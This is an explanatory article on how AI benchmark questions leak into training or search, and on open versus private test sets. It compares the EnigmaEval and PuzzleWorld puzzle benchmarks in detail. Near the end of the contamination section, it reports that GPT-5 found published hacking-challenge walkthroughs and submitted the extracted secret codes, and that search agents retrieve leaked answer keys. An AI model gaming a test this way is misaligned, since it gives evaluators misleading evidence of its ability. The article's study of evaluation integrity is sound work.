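# Private test sets and open annotated benchmarks for measuring AI reasoning

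## How test questions leak, and what publishing them is good for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reasoning benchmark contains questions that have to be worked out, such as solving a mathematics problem or logic puzzle, or finding a fault in a computer program. Its builders must decide how much of it to publish. A private test set is a set of unpublished questions and answers used only for evaluation. An open annotated benchmark is published in full, including the answers and worked solutions or other labels. Withholding the questions helps keep them out of models' training data, while publishing them lets anyone check the scores and study the mistakes.

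A model's score on a 500-question test is useful mainly as evidence of how it would do on similar questions it hasn't been asked, much as a poll of a thousand voters is evidence about an electorate. If the model gets 400 of the 500 right, and the questions are a random sample of a certain kind of problem, its success rate on that kind of problem is probably within 3.5 percentage points of 80%. That margin accounts only for chance in which questions were picked. If the model saw some of the questions beforehand, its score can greatly overstate its ability, and a longer test drawn from the same leaked source won't correct the error.

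### Three routes to the answer

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, or close variants of them, before or during the test, so that its score overstates its ability. An invented puzzle will serve to show how it happens. Ana, Ben and Cy own a cat, a dog and a parrot, one each. Ana is allergic to fur and Ben's pet barks. Who owns the cat? (Cy does.)

The oldest way for test questions to leak is through the training text. Companies train models on enormous collections of web pages, and if a blog post printed the pet puzzle with its answer, a model trained on that post may recall "Cy" without using the clues. Developers try to remove such pages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its methods in the system card (a technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It dropped documents with five or more exact question-and-answer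 pairs from the tests it reports, and for longer tests it dropped documents whose wording overlapped heavily with them. Questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, still remained in the training text. One of them asks for a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and then for the sum of the numerator and denominator. Claude's working arrived at 27903/32768, whose numbers add up to 60,671, but the model then wrote 237, which is correct. It had subtracted one too many (the right fraction reduces to 109/128), so the answer cannot have come from the working. Anthropic searched the training text and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers.

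Test questions can also leak in reworded form, which is called paraphrase contamination. Suppose the training text did not include the pet puzzle but did include this one: Dee, Eli and Fay grow roses, cacti and tomatoes, one each; Dee avoids thorns and Eli's plants stand in sand; who grows the roses? The steps to the solution are the same, but a filter that looks for matching text would miss it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

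How much of this counts as a leak is debatable. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues count any training example that states the same task, or a broader one that includes it. Under that definition, an ordinary programming tutorial can contaminate the test. To address this, they trained models further on equivalents of some of a benchmark's questions and checked where scores rose. Scores usually rose on the benchmark's other questions too but mostly stayed about the same on related benchmarks, which looks more like learning the test than learning the skill. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on one of the related benchmarks, so a real improvement might not have shown.

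The newest route does not involve training. A model with web access can search for the pet puzzle during the test, find the page where the answers are posted, and copy "Cy". Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. This changes the score on the whole test by half a point at most, which matters only when the leading models are nearly tied.

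Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, report a larger effect, up to 4%, but their own counts weaken that claim. An agent scored 24.8% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 20.8% on the 77 of those for which its searches turned up no benchmark-related page, a gap that matches the reported 4%. The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, so most of the gap must have another source, perhaps chance or the other 72 questions being easier. The problem is worse for older tests such as MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical exams, where the agent could find the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions Wang and colleagues used.

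CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can look up solutions even when the test is newer than the model. It found in its own logs that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded published walkthroughs of hacking challenges, extracted the secret code that proves success, and submitted it.

### Who may see the questions

Benchmark builders have settled on several arrangements between full publication and full secrecy.

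| Access | What outsiders get | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Questions, answers, sometimes worked solutions | Nothing | All three routes |
| Questions public, answers withheld | Questions, and scores from the organiser | Copying the official answers | Anyone can solve the questions and post or train on the results |
| Access on request | Everything, after accepting terms | Most automatic collection of web pages | Any approved user can post a copy |
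| Semi-private | Scores, perhaps a few samples | Finding the test on the web | Companies receive the questions whenever their models take the test |
| Private, on the evaluator's own machines | Scores, perhaps a few samples | The web and the companies' servers | Leaks by people who wrote or handled the questions |

Terms of access protect test questions only weakly. Han and colleagues note that anyone with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face can re-upload it publicly, deliberately or by accident. The copies of Humanity's Last Exam that their agents found were third-party uploads of this kind.

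Whether a test set is private or only semi-private depends on where the model runs. Most leading models run only on their makers' servers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues write that a person who sits a school exam forgets most of the questions, whereas every call to a company's server contains the full text of the question, which the company could log and later train on. Many sets that their owners call private are therefore only semi-private once someone has tested a commercial model on them.

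Evaluators deal with this by contract. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, sends companies its semi-private questions only if they agree not to store any of the data. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would keep all prompts to its new model Claude Fable 5 for at least 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic has since offered customers an alternative, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, but the company would then have to give the evaluator the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Google DeepMind (2026) described the same choice when it announced a pilot meant to avoid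 it.

### Canary strings

Authors who publish a test can still ask developers not to train on it. They can add a canary string, a long, unique run of characters, to the test's files. Developers can then search their training text for the string and remove every document that contains it. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical-physics calculations, has a canary string in every item, ending in the words "do not train". The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that developers who filtered for it would also remove tests they didn't know about.

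All of this depends on voluntary cooperation. A developer can skip the filter, and a person who copies a question into a forum can leave out the string. A canary also doesn't stop an agent from finding the page through search during a test and reading it. The LessWrong post lists five models that have reproduced a canary string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's case is puzzling because Anthropic says it filtered for canaries. According to the post, Google chose not to filter for them and instead removes text that contains known test questions. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini, Google's model, defends this as the stronger method because it works on copies that have lost the string. But it requires a list of the questions, which a developer lacks for an obscure benchmark, so it is probably sensible to do both. A model that can recite a canary must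 have seen a document that contained it, but that document may have been a blog post about testing rather than a test.

### What "reproducible" can mean

People often complain that nobody can reproduce the results of private tests, but "reproduce" can mean several different things that a sceptical reader might want to do.

One way to check a score is to run the same test again and see whether the result is the same. Anyone who can use the model can do this with a public test, though the result may change if the model searches the live web during the test, because a benchmark's difficulty changes as pages appear and vanish (Chen et al., 2026). With a private set, only the holder can rerun the test, so outsiders have to ask. *MedPhysBench* reduces how much they must take on trust. It publishes a practice set, runs its 1,200 hidden questions for any developer who requests it, and has posted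 a cryptographic fingerprint of those questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. If the questions are ever released, readers could use the fingerprint to confirm that they are the originals, but not to judge whether they are good.

Open tests have a clear advantage when somebody has to check the individual items and the grading. Anthropic's system card gives an example from the airline section of τ²-bench, a public test in which models handle customer-service requests. Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. After Anthropic corrected faults it had found in the tasks and the grading, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%, a ten-point difference that the faults had hidden. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome because its own models were being tested, but it sent the corrections to the benchmark's developers, and others can judge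 them too because the tasks are public. If the test had been private, its holder would have had to notice the faults itself or invite someone in to look.

The remaining option is to try to repeat the finding by writing new questions of the same kind and checking whether the models rank in the same order, with similar scores. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, to see how inflated its scores had become. In principle this also works for a private set, because the people writing the new questions need only a precise description of the old ones, not the questions themselves.

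Truong and colleagues distinguish between benchmark content and benchmark design. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining marks into one score. Design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The two can have different levels of access. The College Board keeps live questions for the SAT, the American university-entrance exam, confidential, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues recommend the same split for AI. If a private test set has a published design, an outsider can repeat the finding on new items, but if the design is also secret, the outsider has only the score.

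Published test content varies in how much detail it includes. The final answer to the pet puzzle is one word, and a model that guesses at random will get it right a third of the time. The reference steps are the human-written reasoning that leads to that word: Ana's allergy leaves her the parrot, a barking pet is a dog, so the cat is Cy's. Final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer is correct, doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a correctly reasoned answer, and it would not have shown how Claude reached 237. A reader who has the reference steps can compare them with what the model wrote and find where it went wrong. The benchmarks EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld both include puzzles from an event called Puzzled Pint, but only PuzzleWorld publishes such steps.

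### What each side has to show

The main argument for keeping test questions private is that a published question cannot be made secret again. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a private test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, observe that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed most paraphrases, canaries work only if developers choose to exclude the text they mark, and a new test does not stop a model from searching for the answers. Secrecy keeps the questions from careless and dishonest developers alike, before any leak happens. Truong and colleagues add that, in many formal economic models of incentives, people have less reason to game a measure when they do not know exactly how they will be measured. If these arguments are right, models should score about as well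 on freshly written questions as on private sets, and private tests should keep separating strong models from weak ones after comparable public tests have stopped doing so.

The main argument for openness is that outsiders have to trust the owner of a private test when they cannot check its scores. The owner may have made mistakes that no outsider can find, or may have business with the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues raise the concern about business ties with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and also runs a private leaderboard for their models. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private testing by a trusted third party makes independent verification harder. Advocates of full openness would handle leaks by continually adding new questions, although this would make scores harder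 to compare from year to year. A score of 60% also doesn't show what went wrong in the other 40%, which is often what a researcher most wants to know. Advocates therefore expect open benchmarks to produce corrections and explanations of failure that private ones cannot match, and expect these benefits to outweigh the accuracy lost to leakage.

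## EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld: one puzzle archive, two access policies

In a puzzle hunt, teams compete to solve a series of puzzles that come without instructions. Irpan, who has solved and written puzzles for years, explains in *Puzzles* that a typical puzzle gives solvers some data, and they must first work out how to use it. The answer is usually an English word or phrase, and solvers can generally tell when their approach is right.

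A simple puzzle might consist only of the text "2 Cake, 6 Pudding, 5 Shortening". A solver may guess that each number picks out a letter of the word after it, which gives "ant". Most real puzzles chain several such tricks. In one, solvers answer a set of clues, write the answers into a circular diagram, read the words around the circle and pick out letters that spell ROLL WITH IT. These puzzles are convenient for a benchmark because a solver is unlikely to guess such a phrase and a computer can check it by comparing two strings. However, the answer is also short enough for a model to memorise.

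### Two benchmarks from the same archive

Scale AI's *EnigmaEval* (2025) contains 1,184 such puzzles from eight sources. Scale built it with the Center for AI Safety and MIT, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The 949 "normal" puzzles come from five sources, most of them aimed at beginners. One is Puzzled Pint, a monthly event where teams solve puzzles in a pub. The 235 "hard" puzzles come mainly from contests for experienced solvers, such as the MIT Mystery Hunt.

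Scale collected the puzzles from online archives as PDF files and web pages. It left out puzzles that need audio, video or interaction, as well as most meta-puzzles, which combine the answers to other puzzles. Annotators then transcribed each puzzle into a standard layout of text and images, removed anything that identified its source, and checked the answer. By testing models on both the original and the transcription, Scale can tell whether a model fails because it cannot read the page or because it cannot solve the puzzle. A program grades the final answer by matching it against the key.

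Scale kept the puzzles and solutions private, and anyone who wanted access had to fill in a request form. Scale said this was to protect the benchmark's integrity and to respect the wishes of puzzle authors who didn't want their work distributed widely. The second reason applies to only part of the collection. Authors such as Mark Halpin, who writes an annual hunt, had given Scale individual permission, but Puzzled Pint and at least two other sources had already released their puzzles under Creative Commons licences, which let others copy and share them on certain conditions.

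Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *PuzzleWorld*, using that licence to publish 667 Puzzled Pint puzzles. They gathered more than 700 from 2010 to 2025 and discarded those with incomplete solutions, several valid answers or a physical task. Each puzzle comes as an image of the original page, with its answer, a difficulty rating, labels for the skills it needs, a link to the source, and reference steps written by human annotators.

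The two sets probably share many puzzles. Puzzled Pint produces about five to seven puzzles a month, or roughly 900 to 1,260 in fifteen years, so the 700 that Li and colleagues collected must be more than half of its total.

### What privacy could protect

EnigmaEval's files were private, but much of their content had been on the web for years. Scale could protect only its own staff's additions, which were still worth protecting. Li and colleagues found that text-recognition software often misreads Puzzled Pint's solutions, which are images, so a company that collects web text for training may have got little from them. A clean transcription with the answer beside it is much easier to train on. A developer could also have used the assembled answer file to identify the puzzles in the test.

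Scale had no control over the original archives or what other people did with them. A copy of PuzzleWorld has been on Hugging Face since June 2025, more than a year before Scale opened its own set. Developers could therefore download answers and written solutions to a large part of the Puzzled Pint archive without using Scale's files. They might have done so in good faith, because Li and colleagues offer PuzzleWorld for training as well as testing, and trained a small model on 80% of the puzzles themselves. A company that did the same and then tested its model on EnigmaEval would have trained on some of the test questions, possibly without the company or Scale noticing.

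Testing the models also exposed EnigmaEval's questions, because Scale sent them to the companies' servers. After that, the benchmark was semi-private at best. Epoch AI notes that Scale tested most models after the benchmark's release and marked their scores with a warning about contamination.

### PuzzleWorld's check for memorised puzzles

Li and colleagues tried to find out whether a model had memorised their puzzles. A Puzzled Pint puzzle usually has a short introduction, called flavour text, which often hides a hint. They took 84 puzzles that OpenAI's o3 had solved, picked 40 at random, and asked o3 to reproduce the introductions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compared the results with the originals and found no match. (The 84 is slightly puzzling, because o3's reported accuracy of 14.22% implies about 95 solved puzzles.)

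Sampling from the solved puzzles was sensible, since that is where memory would have helped. Finding no cases in 40 is still compatible with a true rate of about 7.5%, because at that rate 40 independent draws would include no cases roughly one time in twenty. The sample covered nearly half of the 84 solved puzzles, so the limit for that set is tighter, at about four puzzles. Even a 7.5% rate would account for only about one point of o3's 14%, so the size of the sample is a fairly minor weakness.

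A more serious problem is that the check tests whether a model can recite a puzzle's introduction rather than whether it remembers the answer. A model could remember that the answer to "Eros's Arrows" is AMOUR without being able to recite that puzzle's introduction. A more direct check would give the model only the title and ask for the answer. Li and colleagues also didn't run their check on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score in their paper, 18%.

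They have some better evidence from reading the models' responses. They found no case like Claude's unexplained 237 on the AIME question, where a model reached the right answer without showing the necessary reasoning. This makes it unlikely that models were recalling answers alone. But a model that had read the solution could have recalled the reasoning along with the answer, and its response would look the same.

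### From 6% to 39%

Scale released EnigmaEval openly on July 23, 2026, so outsiders can now inspect the questions and rerun the test without Scale's permission, which they previously needed. The open set has 1,161 puzzles, 23 fewer than the original, according to the current version of Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *EnigmaEval*. Scale doesn't explain on the page why it dropped the 23 puzzles.

Scores had risen a great deal by then.

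| Model | Score | Puzzles in the set | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (released December 2024) | 5.65% | 1,184 | about 67 |
| Best model on the list of July 2025 | 13.09% | 1,184 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5, on the list of October 2026 | 39.28% | 1,161 | 456 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.12% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36.78%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so both are too close to Claude Fable 5 to rank with confidence. The top five include no models from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 series, so 39% probably understates what the best current models can do. PuzzleWorld's published scores are even older, and the highest that Li and colleagues report is 18%.

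The 23 dropped puzzles explain almost none of the rise. All five leading scores correspond to whole numbers of puzzles out of 1,161, but none does out of 1,184, so Scale must have calculated them on the smaller set. Claude Fable 5 would have scored 38.5% on the old set if it had failed all the dropped puzzles and 40.5% if it had solved them all.

Training on Scale's open release can't explain it either, because the leading models were trained too early. Claude Fable 5 was already out in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends no later than April 2026, according to dates that Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected from the companies for *Puzzling-Bench*.

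Exposure to the archive and to PuzzleWorld is harder to rule out. Claude Fable 5 solved about 300 more puzzles than the best model of July 2025, and PuzzleWorld contains 667 puzzles with answers, so exposure could in principle account for the whole difference. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a similar drift in tests of web research. It reports on a study by Chinese researchers in which newer models have memorized more of the facts that a fixed test requires, making the test easier over time.

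There is reason to doubt that o1 solved most of its 67 normal puzzles by recalling answers from the archives. Solutions to the hard puzzles had also been online, so it should have recalled a few of those too, yet it solved none of the 235 in three attempts at the whole set. This argument covers only the models of early 2025, and larger models trained on more text may remember more. But o3 and Gemini 3 Pro later failed more than four-fifths of the Puzzled Pint puzzles in PuzzleWorld, most of which had been on the web for years. Models evidently couldn't reliably recall answers just because they were in a public archive, although PuzzleWorld's clean text might make that possible.

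Models have also improved on other puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of pencil puzzle, which are logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, and o3 solved 3%. Success rates rose steeply from about November 2025, the same period in which EnigmaEval scores tripled, although the two benchmarks use quite different puzzles.

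*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) comes closer to testing what a puzzle hunt demands. Eisner used a program to generate stories that each conceal a problem, then gave them to 25 leading models without telling them the question. Because the stories are new, the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Scores ranged from 4 to 80 out of 100, though the models differed much less in how well they recovered the facts of the story. Most scored 9 to 37 points higher when they were told the question. These scores can't be converted into EnigmaEval scores, because EnigmaEval's puzzles are more varied and rely heavily on images. Still, some 2026 models can find an unstated question in material they haven't seen, which is the skill a puzzle hunt is supposed to test.

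Most of the rise is probably a real improvement in solving puzzles, but the published scores don't show how much. Better reasoning may not be the only cause. Scale ran the leading models at high effort settings, which let them work on each puzzle for longer, and newer models may be better at reading pictures and diagrams. Li and colleagues gave o3 typed copies of a small sample of text-only puzzles and found no significant improvement. This suggests that reading words on the page was not its main difficulty, but they didn't test diagrams that way.

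Although PuzzleWorld and EnigmaEval draw on the same archive, their published results don't show how much secrecy affects scores. If publication inflates scores, a model should do better on PuzzleWorld than on comparable puzzles in EnigmaEval. GPT-4o scored 1.83% on PuzzleWorld and 1.00% on EnigmaEval's normal puzzles, but each score represents at most a dozen solved puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% on PuzzleWorld, about half of what the later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored on EnigmaEval. That is the opposite of what inflation would produce, but the models and the puzzles both differ. Now that both sets are open, a researcher could run the same model on both versions of the Puzzled Pint puzzles that appear in both, which would show whether the format matters but could no longer measure the effect of secrecy.

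Checking when puzzles were posted is a better way to detect memorisation. Sharma and colleagues collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems, and recorded the date of each one. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 74.8% of a sample of 255. The sample includes 56 puzzles posted after the model's training data ends, so it can't have learned them in training. If the model did much worse on those than on the older ones, memorisation would be one possible explanation.

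Sharma and colleagues consider this check useful but not decisive. New puzzles may be harder or easier than old ones, and 56 is a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 75%, chance alone could easily move its result by 11 points in either direction. The same method would work for Puzzled Pint, which publishes new puzzles every month, and Li and colleagues propose adding these to PuzzleWorld as they appear. But Puzzled Pint publishes only about 60 to 84 puzzles a year, so a comparison based on one year's puzzles would also detect only a large effect.

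### Finding the answer during the test

Scale doesn't mention web search in its description of its method, so search-time contamination probably didn't affect the EnigmaEval leaderboard. But it matters to anyone who runs either benchmark with a search agent, and more people are likely to do that now that both are open.

No study discussed here measured search-time contamination on puzzle hunts, so we have to estimate its size from other kinds of test. Besides the leaked copies of Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues at Scale found that agents had retrieved copies of about 1% of the questions in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA, two other public tests. These percentages are probably too low, because the researchers counted only copies on Hugging Face whose web address contained the name of the test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agents were no more accurate on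 the questions for which they had found a copy than on the rest. The researchers also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues told Perplexity's agents to ignore any page published after the benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later copies and discussions of the questions had been helping the agents. A date cutoff is a reasonable safeguard when experts write new questions for a test, but it would do little for EnigmaEval or PuzzleWorld, because the puzzles and their solutions were online before either benchmark existed.

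Medical tests are a closer match, since many reuse old exam questions that students have copied all over the web. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 questions of one such test, MedQA. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leakage barely inflated its score on a test it could already do.

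A score can be inflated more when the model would otherwise get more questions wrong. On MedMCQA, another test in the same study, an open agent called Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions online and got 481 of those right. Without web access, it had answered 72% of the whole test correctly. At that rate, it would have got about 367 of the 507 right, lowering its overall score by five points. This estimate is rough, because the questions it looked up may not have been typical, but it exceeds Wang and colleagues' maximum of 4%. Scores on puzzle hunts could be inflated even more, since the best model still fails about 60% of EnigmaEval.

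Restricting the search to curated sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to draw on curated sources such as the medical library PubMed, opened no page with a leaked answer on the MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 78%.

Hacking challenges also resemble puzzle hunts in that competitors post walkthroughs after the contest. CAISI searched its logs of models attempting 40 such challenges and confirmed only four cases in which a model had succeeded by finding a solution online, though the number of attempts per model varied. Successful cheating was therefore rare in 2025. GPT-5 was responsible for three of the cases and o3 for one, while older and weaker models had none. In the logs, models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they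 succeeded.

Puzzled Pint publishes its solutions on its own website, and PuzzleWorld's files link to each puzzle's source. An evaluator who wants to test reasoning with either benchmark would do best to turn off web access. One who wants to test a search agent would have to block both the puzzle archives and copies of the datasets, then check the logs for anything the agent still found.

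## PuzzleWorld's step-by-step solutions: what they reveal about failure

Claude Fable 5 failed about 700 of EnigmaEval's puzzles. It may have misread the pictures, followed a wrong idea or made a mistake on the last letter. PuzzleWorld's reference steps are meant to let researchers distinguish such failures.

### How students wrote the steps

Li and colleagues paid university students $16 an hour to turn Puzzled Pint's published solutions into reference steps. Each step consists of one action and its result. The action might be spotting a pattern, drawing on the page, rearranging letters or extracting a message. The result, such as the word a cipher produces, gives a grader something definite to look for. An average puzzle has 5.4 steps of about 22 words each, and some hard ones have as many as 30. About an eighth of the steps produce something visual, such as a path traced through a maze.

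To check the steps, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o look for ambiguous wording and gaps in the logic. It flagged about 12% of the puzzles. Two people reviewed those and corrected about 11% of the whole set. Verifiers then examined a random 5% of the dataset and judged 96.5% of those annotations correct.

A 5% sample is about 33 puzzles, and no whole number of them makes 96.5%, so the figure probably counts individual steps. If 3.5% of steps are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, about one puzzle in six contains a faulty step. Most of these would have little effect on the scores, since a faulty step matters only if a model's progress ends near it. But anyone who uses a single puzzle as evidence should first read its steps, which are public.

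### From steps to a score

Stepwise accuracy measures how far a model's solution got through the reference steps, as a share of all the steps. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the ROLL WITH IT puzzle, which has seven steps. One model answered the clues (step 1) and wrote the answers into the circular diagram (step 2). It should then have read the words around the circle, but it took the first letter of each word instead and answered GET TO THE BOTTOM OF IT. Its final answer gets no credit, but its stepwise accuracy is 2/7, or 29%.

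GPT-4o grades each solution. It receives the puzzle, the reference steps and the model's solution, and for each reference step it checks whether the solution includes it and reaches the same result. If the last matching step is number *k* out of *n*, the score is *k*/*n*.

This rule allows for people who skip steps. Suppose a solver completes steps 1 and 2 of ROLL WITH IT, skips steps 3 and 4 by guessing, gets step 5 right and then gives up. The score is 5/7, although only three of the steps appear in the solution. A solver who guesses the final answer gets 7/7, because GPT-4o is instructed to accept the last step whenever the answer is right. Li and colleagues give the example of a solver who has the letters I, L and R and correctly guesses ICLR, the name of an AI conference.

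But one grading mistake can change a score a great deal. If GPT-4o wrongly accepted step 6 in the failed solution above, the score would jump from 2/7 to 6/7, whereas a score that counted the steps found would rise only to 3/7. The score also depends on how the annotator divided up the solution, since answering a dozen clues can count for as much as noticing a single hint.

### Equal numbers solved, unequal partial credit

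Nine novices and nine enthusiasts (people who were interested in puzzle hunts or had been to one or two) also took part. Each person tried four puzzles and had an hour for each one. Every solved puzzle has a stepwise accuracy of 100%, so readers can also work out from the published averages how far each group got on the puzzles it failed.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Stepwise accuracy, all puzzles | Stepwise accuracy, failed puzzles only (calculated) |
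|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.00% | 39.99% | 27% |
| GPT-o3 | 14.22% | 39.81% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 3.33% | 13.79% | 11% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview (open model) | 1.36% | 30.23% | 29% |
| Human novices | 13.89% | 23.10% | 11% |
| Human enthusiasts | 44.44% | 51.70% | 13% |

Li and colleagues also list human experts at 100%, but they didn't test any. They assumed the figure based on records of Puzzled Pint events in Syracuse and Bangalore, where the best teams regularly solve all five puzzles within two hours.

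Novices and o3 solved about the same share of puzzles, though the novices' 13.89% comes from only five successes in 36 attempts, so their true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 29%. The gap of nearly 17 points in partial credit is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

The enthusiasts solved three times as many puzzles as o3, yet earned less than half as much credit on the puzzles they failed. A low score on failed puzzles is therefore not a sign of poor reasoning, which makes it doubtful that o3 reasons better than a novice and is only worse at finishing.

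One possible reason is that people tend to solve these puzzles completely or not at all. The hard part is finding the hidden idea, and a person who finds it can usually finish. A model with a huge vocabulary can get credit for answering a page of clues without identifying what the answers are for.

Another possible reason is that the models wrote more down. PuzzleWorld asked them for a step-by-step solution and gave them a long list of common puzzle tricks, while it asked the human participants to explain their solutions in a paragraph. A person who solved half the clues and then ran out of time may not have mentioned them, and GPT-4o can credit only the steps that are written down. Differences in how much each model writes might also explain why QVQ got so much more partial credit than Grok 4 despite solving fewer than half as many puzzles. Comparing each solution's score with its length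 would be an easy way to check.

o3's stepwise accuracy was about 40% on both easy and hard puzzles, even though it solved 18.5% of the easy ones and only 9.6% of the hard ones. This may be because hard puzzles begin with routine work that a model can do and become difficult towards the end. A stepwise accuracy of 40% doesn't mean that a model is 40% of the way to solving puzzle hunts, so the measure is more useful for finding where models fail than for ranking them.

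### Where o3 went wrong

Li and colleagues examined o3's failures and described three main problems. One, which they call myopic reasoning, is that the model sticks with an early idea. In one puzzle, the notes on a musical stave conceal three codes: the first line is binary, the second is Morse and the third is flag semaphore. o3 identified the Morse code and applied it to every line. It described the result as nonsense but didn't try another code.

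o3 also makes mistakes when it turns a picture into text. One puzzle has four interlocking loops of words, arranged like a clover. o3 answered the word clues correctly, then tried to draw the loops with typed characters. The drawing didn't show where the loops cross, so o3 read off the wrong letters.

The remaining problem is tracing or drawing on the page. In a grid puzzle, o3 again answered the clues correctly but failed to follow the path through the grid. The letters along the path spell a clue that begins "BEST MAN TO ROMEO". o3 reported finding FRIAR LAURENCE, which suits the theme but isn't what the path spells.

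Li and colleagues took 30 puzzles that o3 had failed and identified the step responsible for each failure. In 16 of them (53%), that step needed spatial reasoning or sketching. If the 30 were a random sample of o3's failures, the true share would probably be between 36% and 70%. Even 36% is well above the 12% of all reference steps that produce something visual, although the two categories don't match exactly. The sample therefore shows that spatial steps are a major obstacle for o3. However, it is too small to rank the less common causes or to show that spatial steps cause more than half of the failures, and it covers only one model.

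Li and colleagues also report that o3 scored zero on most puzzles, which they take as further evidence that it commits early to wrong ideas. The averages suggest a second kind of failure. If "most" means over half, o3 could have made partial progress on at most 36% of the puzzles, and its stepwise accuracy on those must have been above 70% to bring its overall average up to 39.81%. So when o3 failed, it seems mainly to have either never got started or got most of the way and gone wrong near the end. Early commitment could explain the failures at the start, while the lost layouts and mistraced paths look more like the failures near the end. The two kinds of failure would need different remedies, and final-answer accuracy would not have distinguished them.

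Newer models appear to use pictures better. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% of 100 puzzles with images, but only 28.1% when the images were removed. These puzzles come from a different website and are probably easier than Puzzled Pint's, so the result doesn't show that the spatial obstacle has gone. All nine models they tested also failed on the same 17 text puzzles, several of which hide a message in the way the text is presented. These failures resemble o3's trouble with layout, but finding out whether the cause is the same would require repeating the error analysis on a 2026 model.

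### How far to trust the grader

All the stepwise scores depend on GPT-4o's grading. Li and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 20 random puzzles and found a correlation of 0.829. With only 20 puzzles, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.93. GPT-4o could also be consistently too generous without lowering the correlation. The average difference between the two sets of scores, 0.083, is more informative. It equals a little under half a step on a typical puzzle. An error of that size can't explain the 17-point gap between o3 and the novices, unless GPT-4o grades a person's paragraph differently from a model's list of steps, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

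The grading method also affects the scores. In an earlier version, GPT-4o read the whole solution and named the latest step reached, which sometimes produced scores above 100%. Judging each step separately reduced such errors.

Solvers can also take a route that the annotators didn't foresee. Li and colleagues argue that this is rare, because each step of a puzzle depends on the one before, so any successful route has to rejoin the intended one. They tested the grader by having another model, GPT-5-mini, reword o3's solutions to a tenth of the puzzles. The scores changed by 0.066 on average and correlated at 0.885 with the originals. Rewording the reference steps instead gave similar results. Because a reworded solution still follows the same route, the test doesn't support their conclusion that the grader can reliably credit alternative solutions. A proper test would use solutions in which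 people had made real progress by another method.

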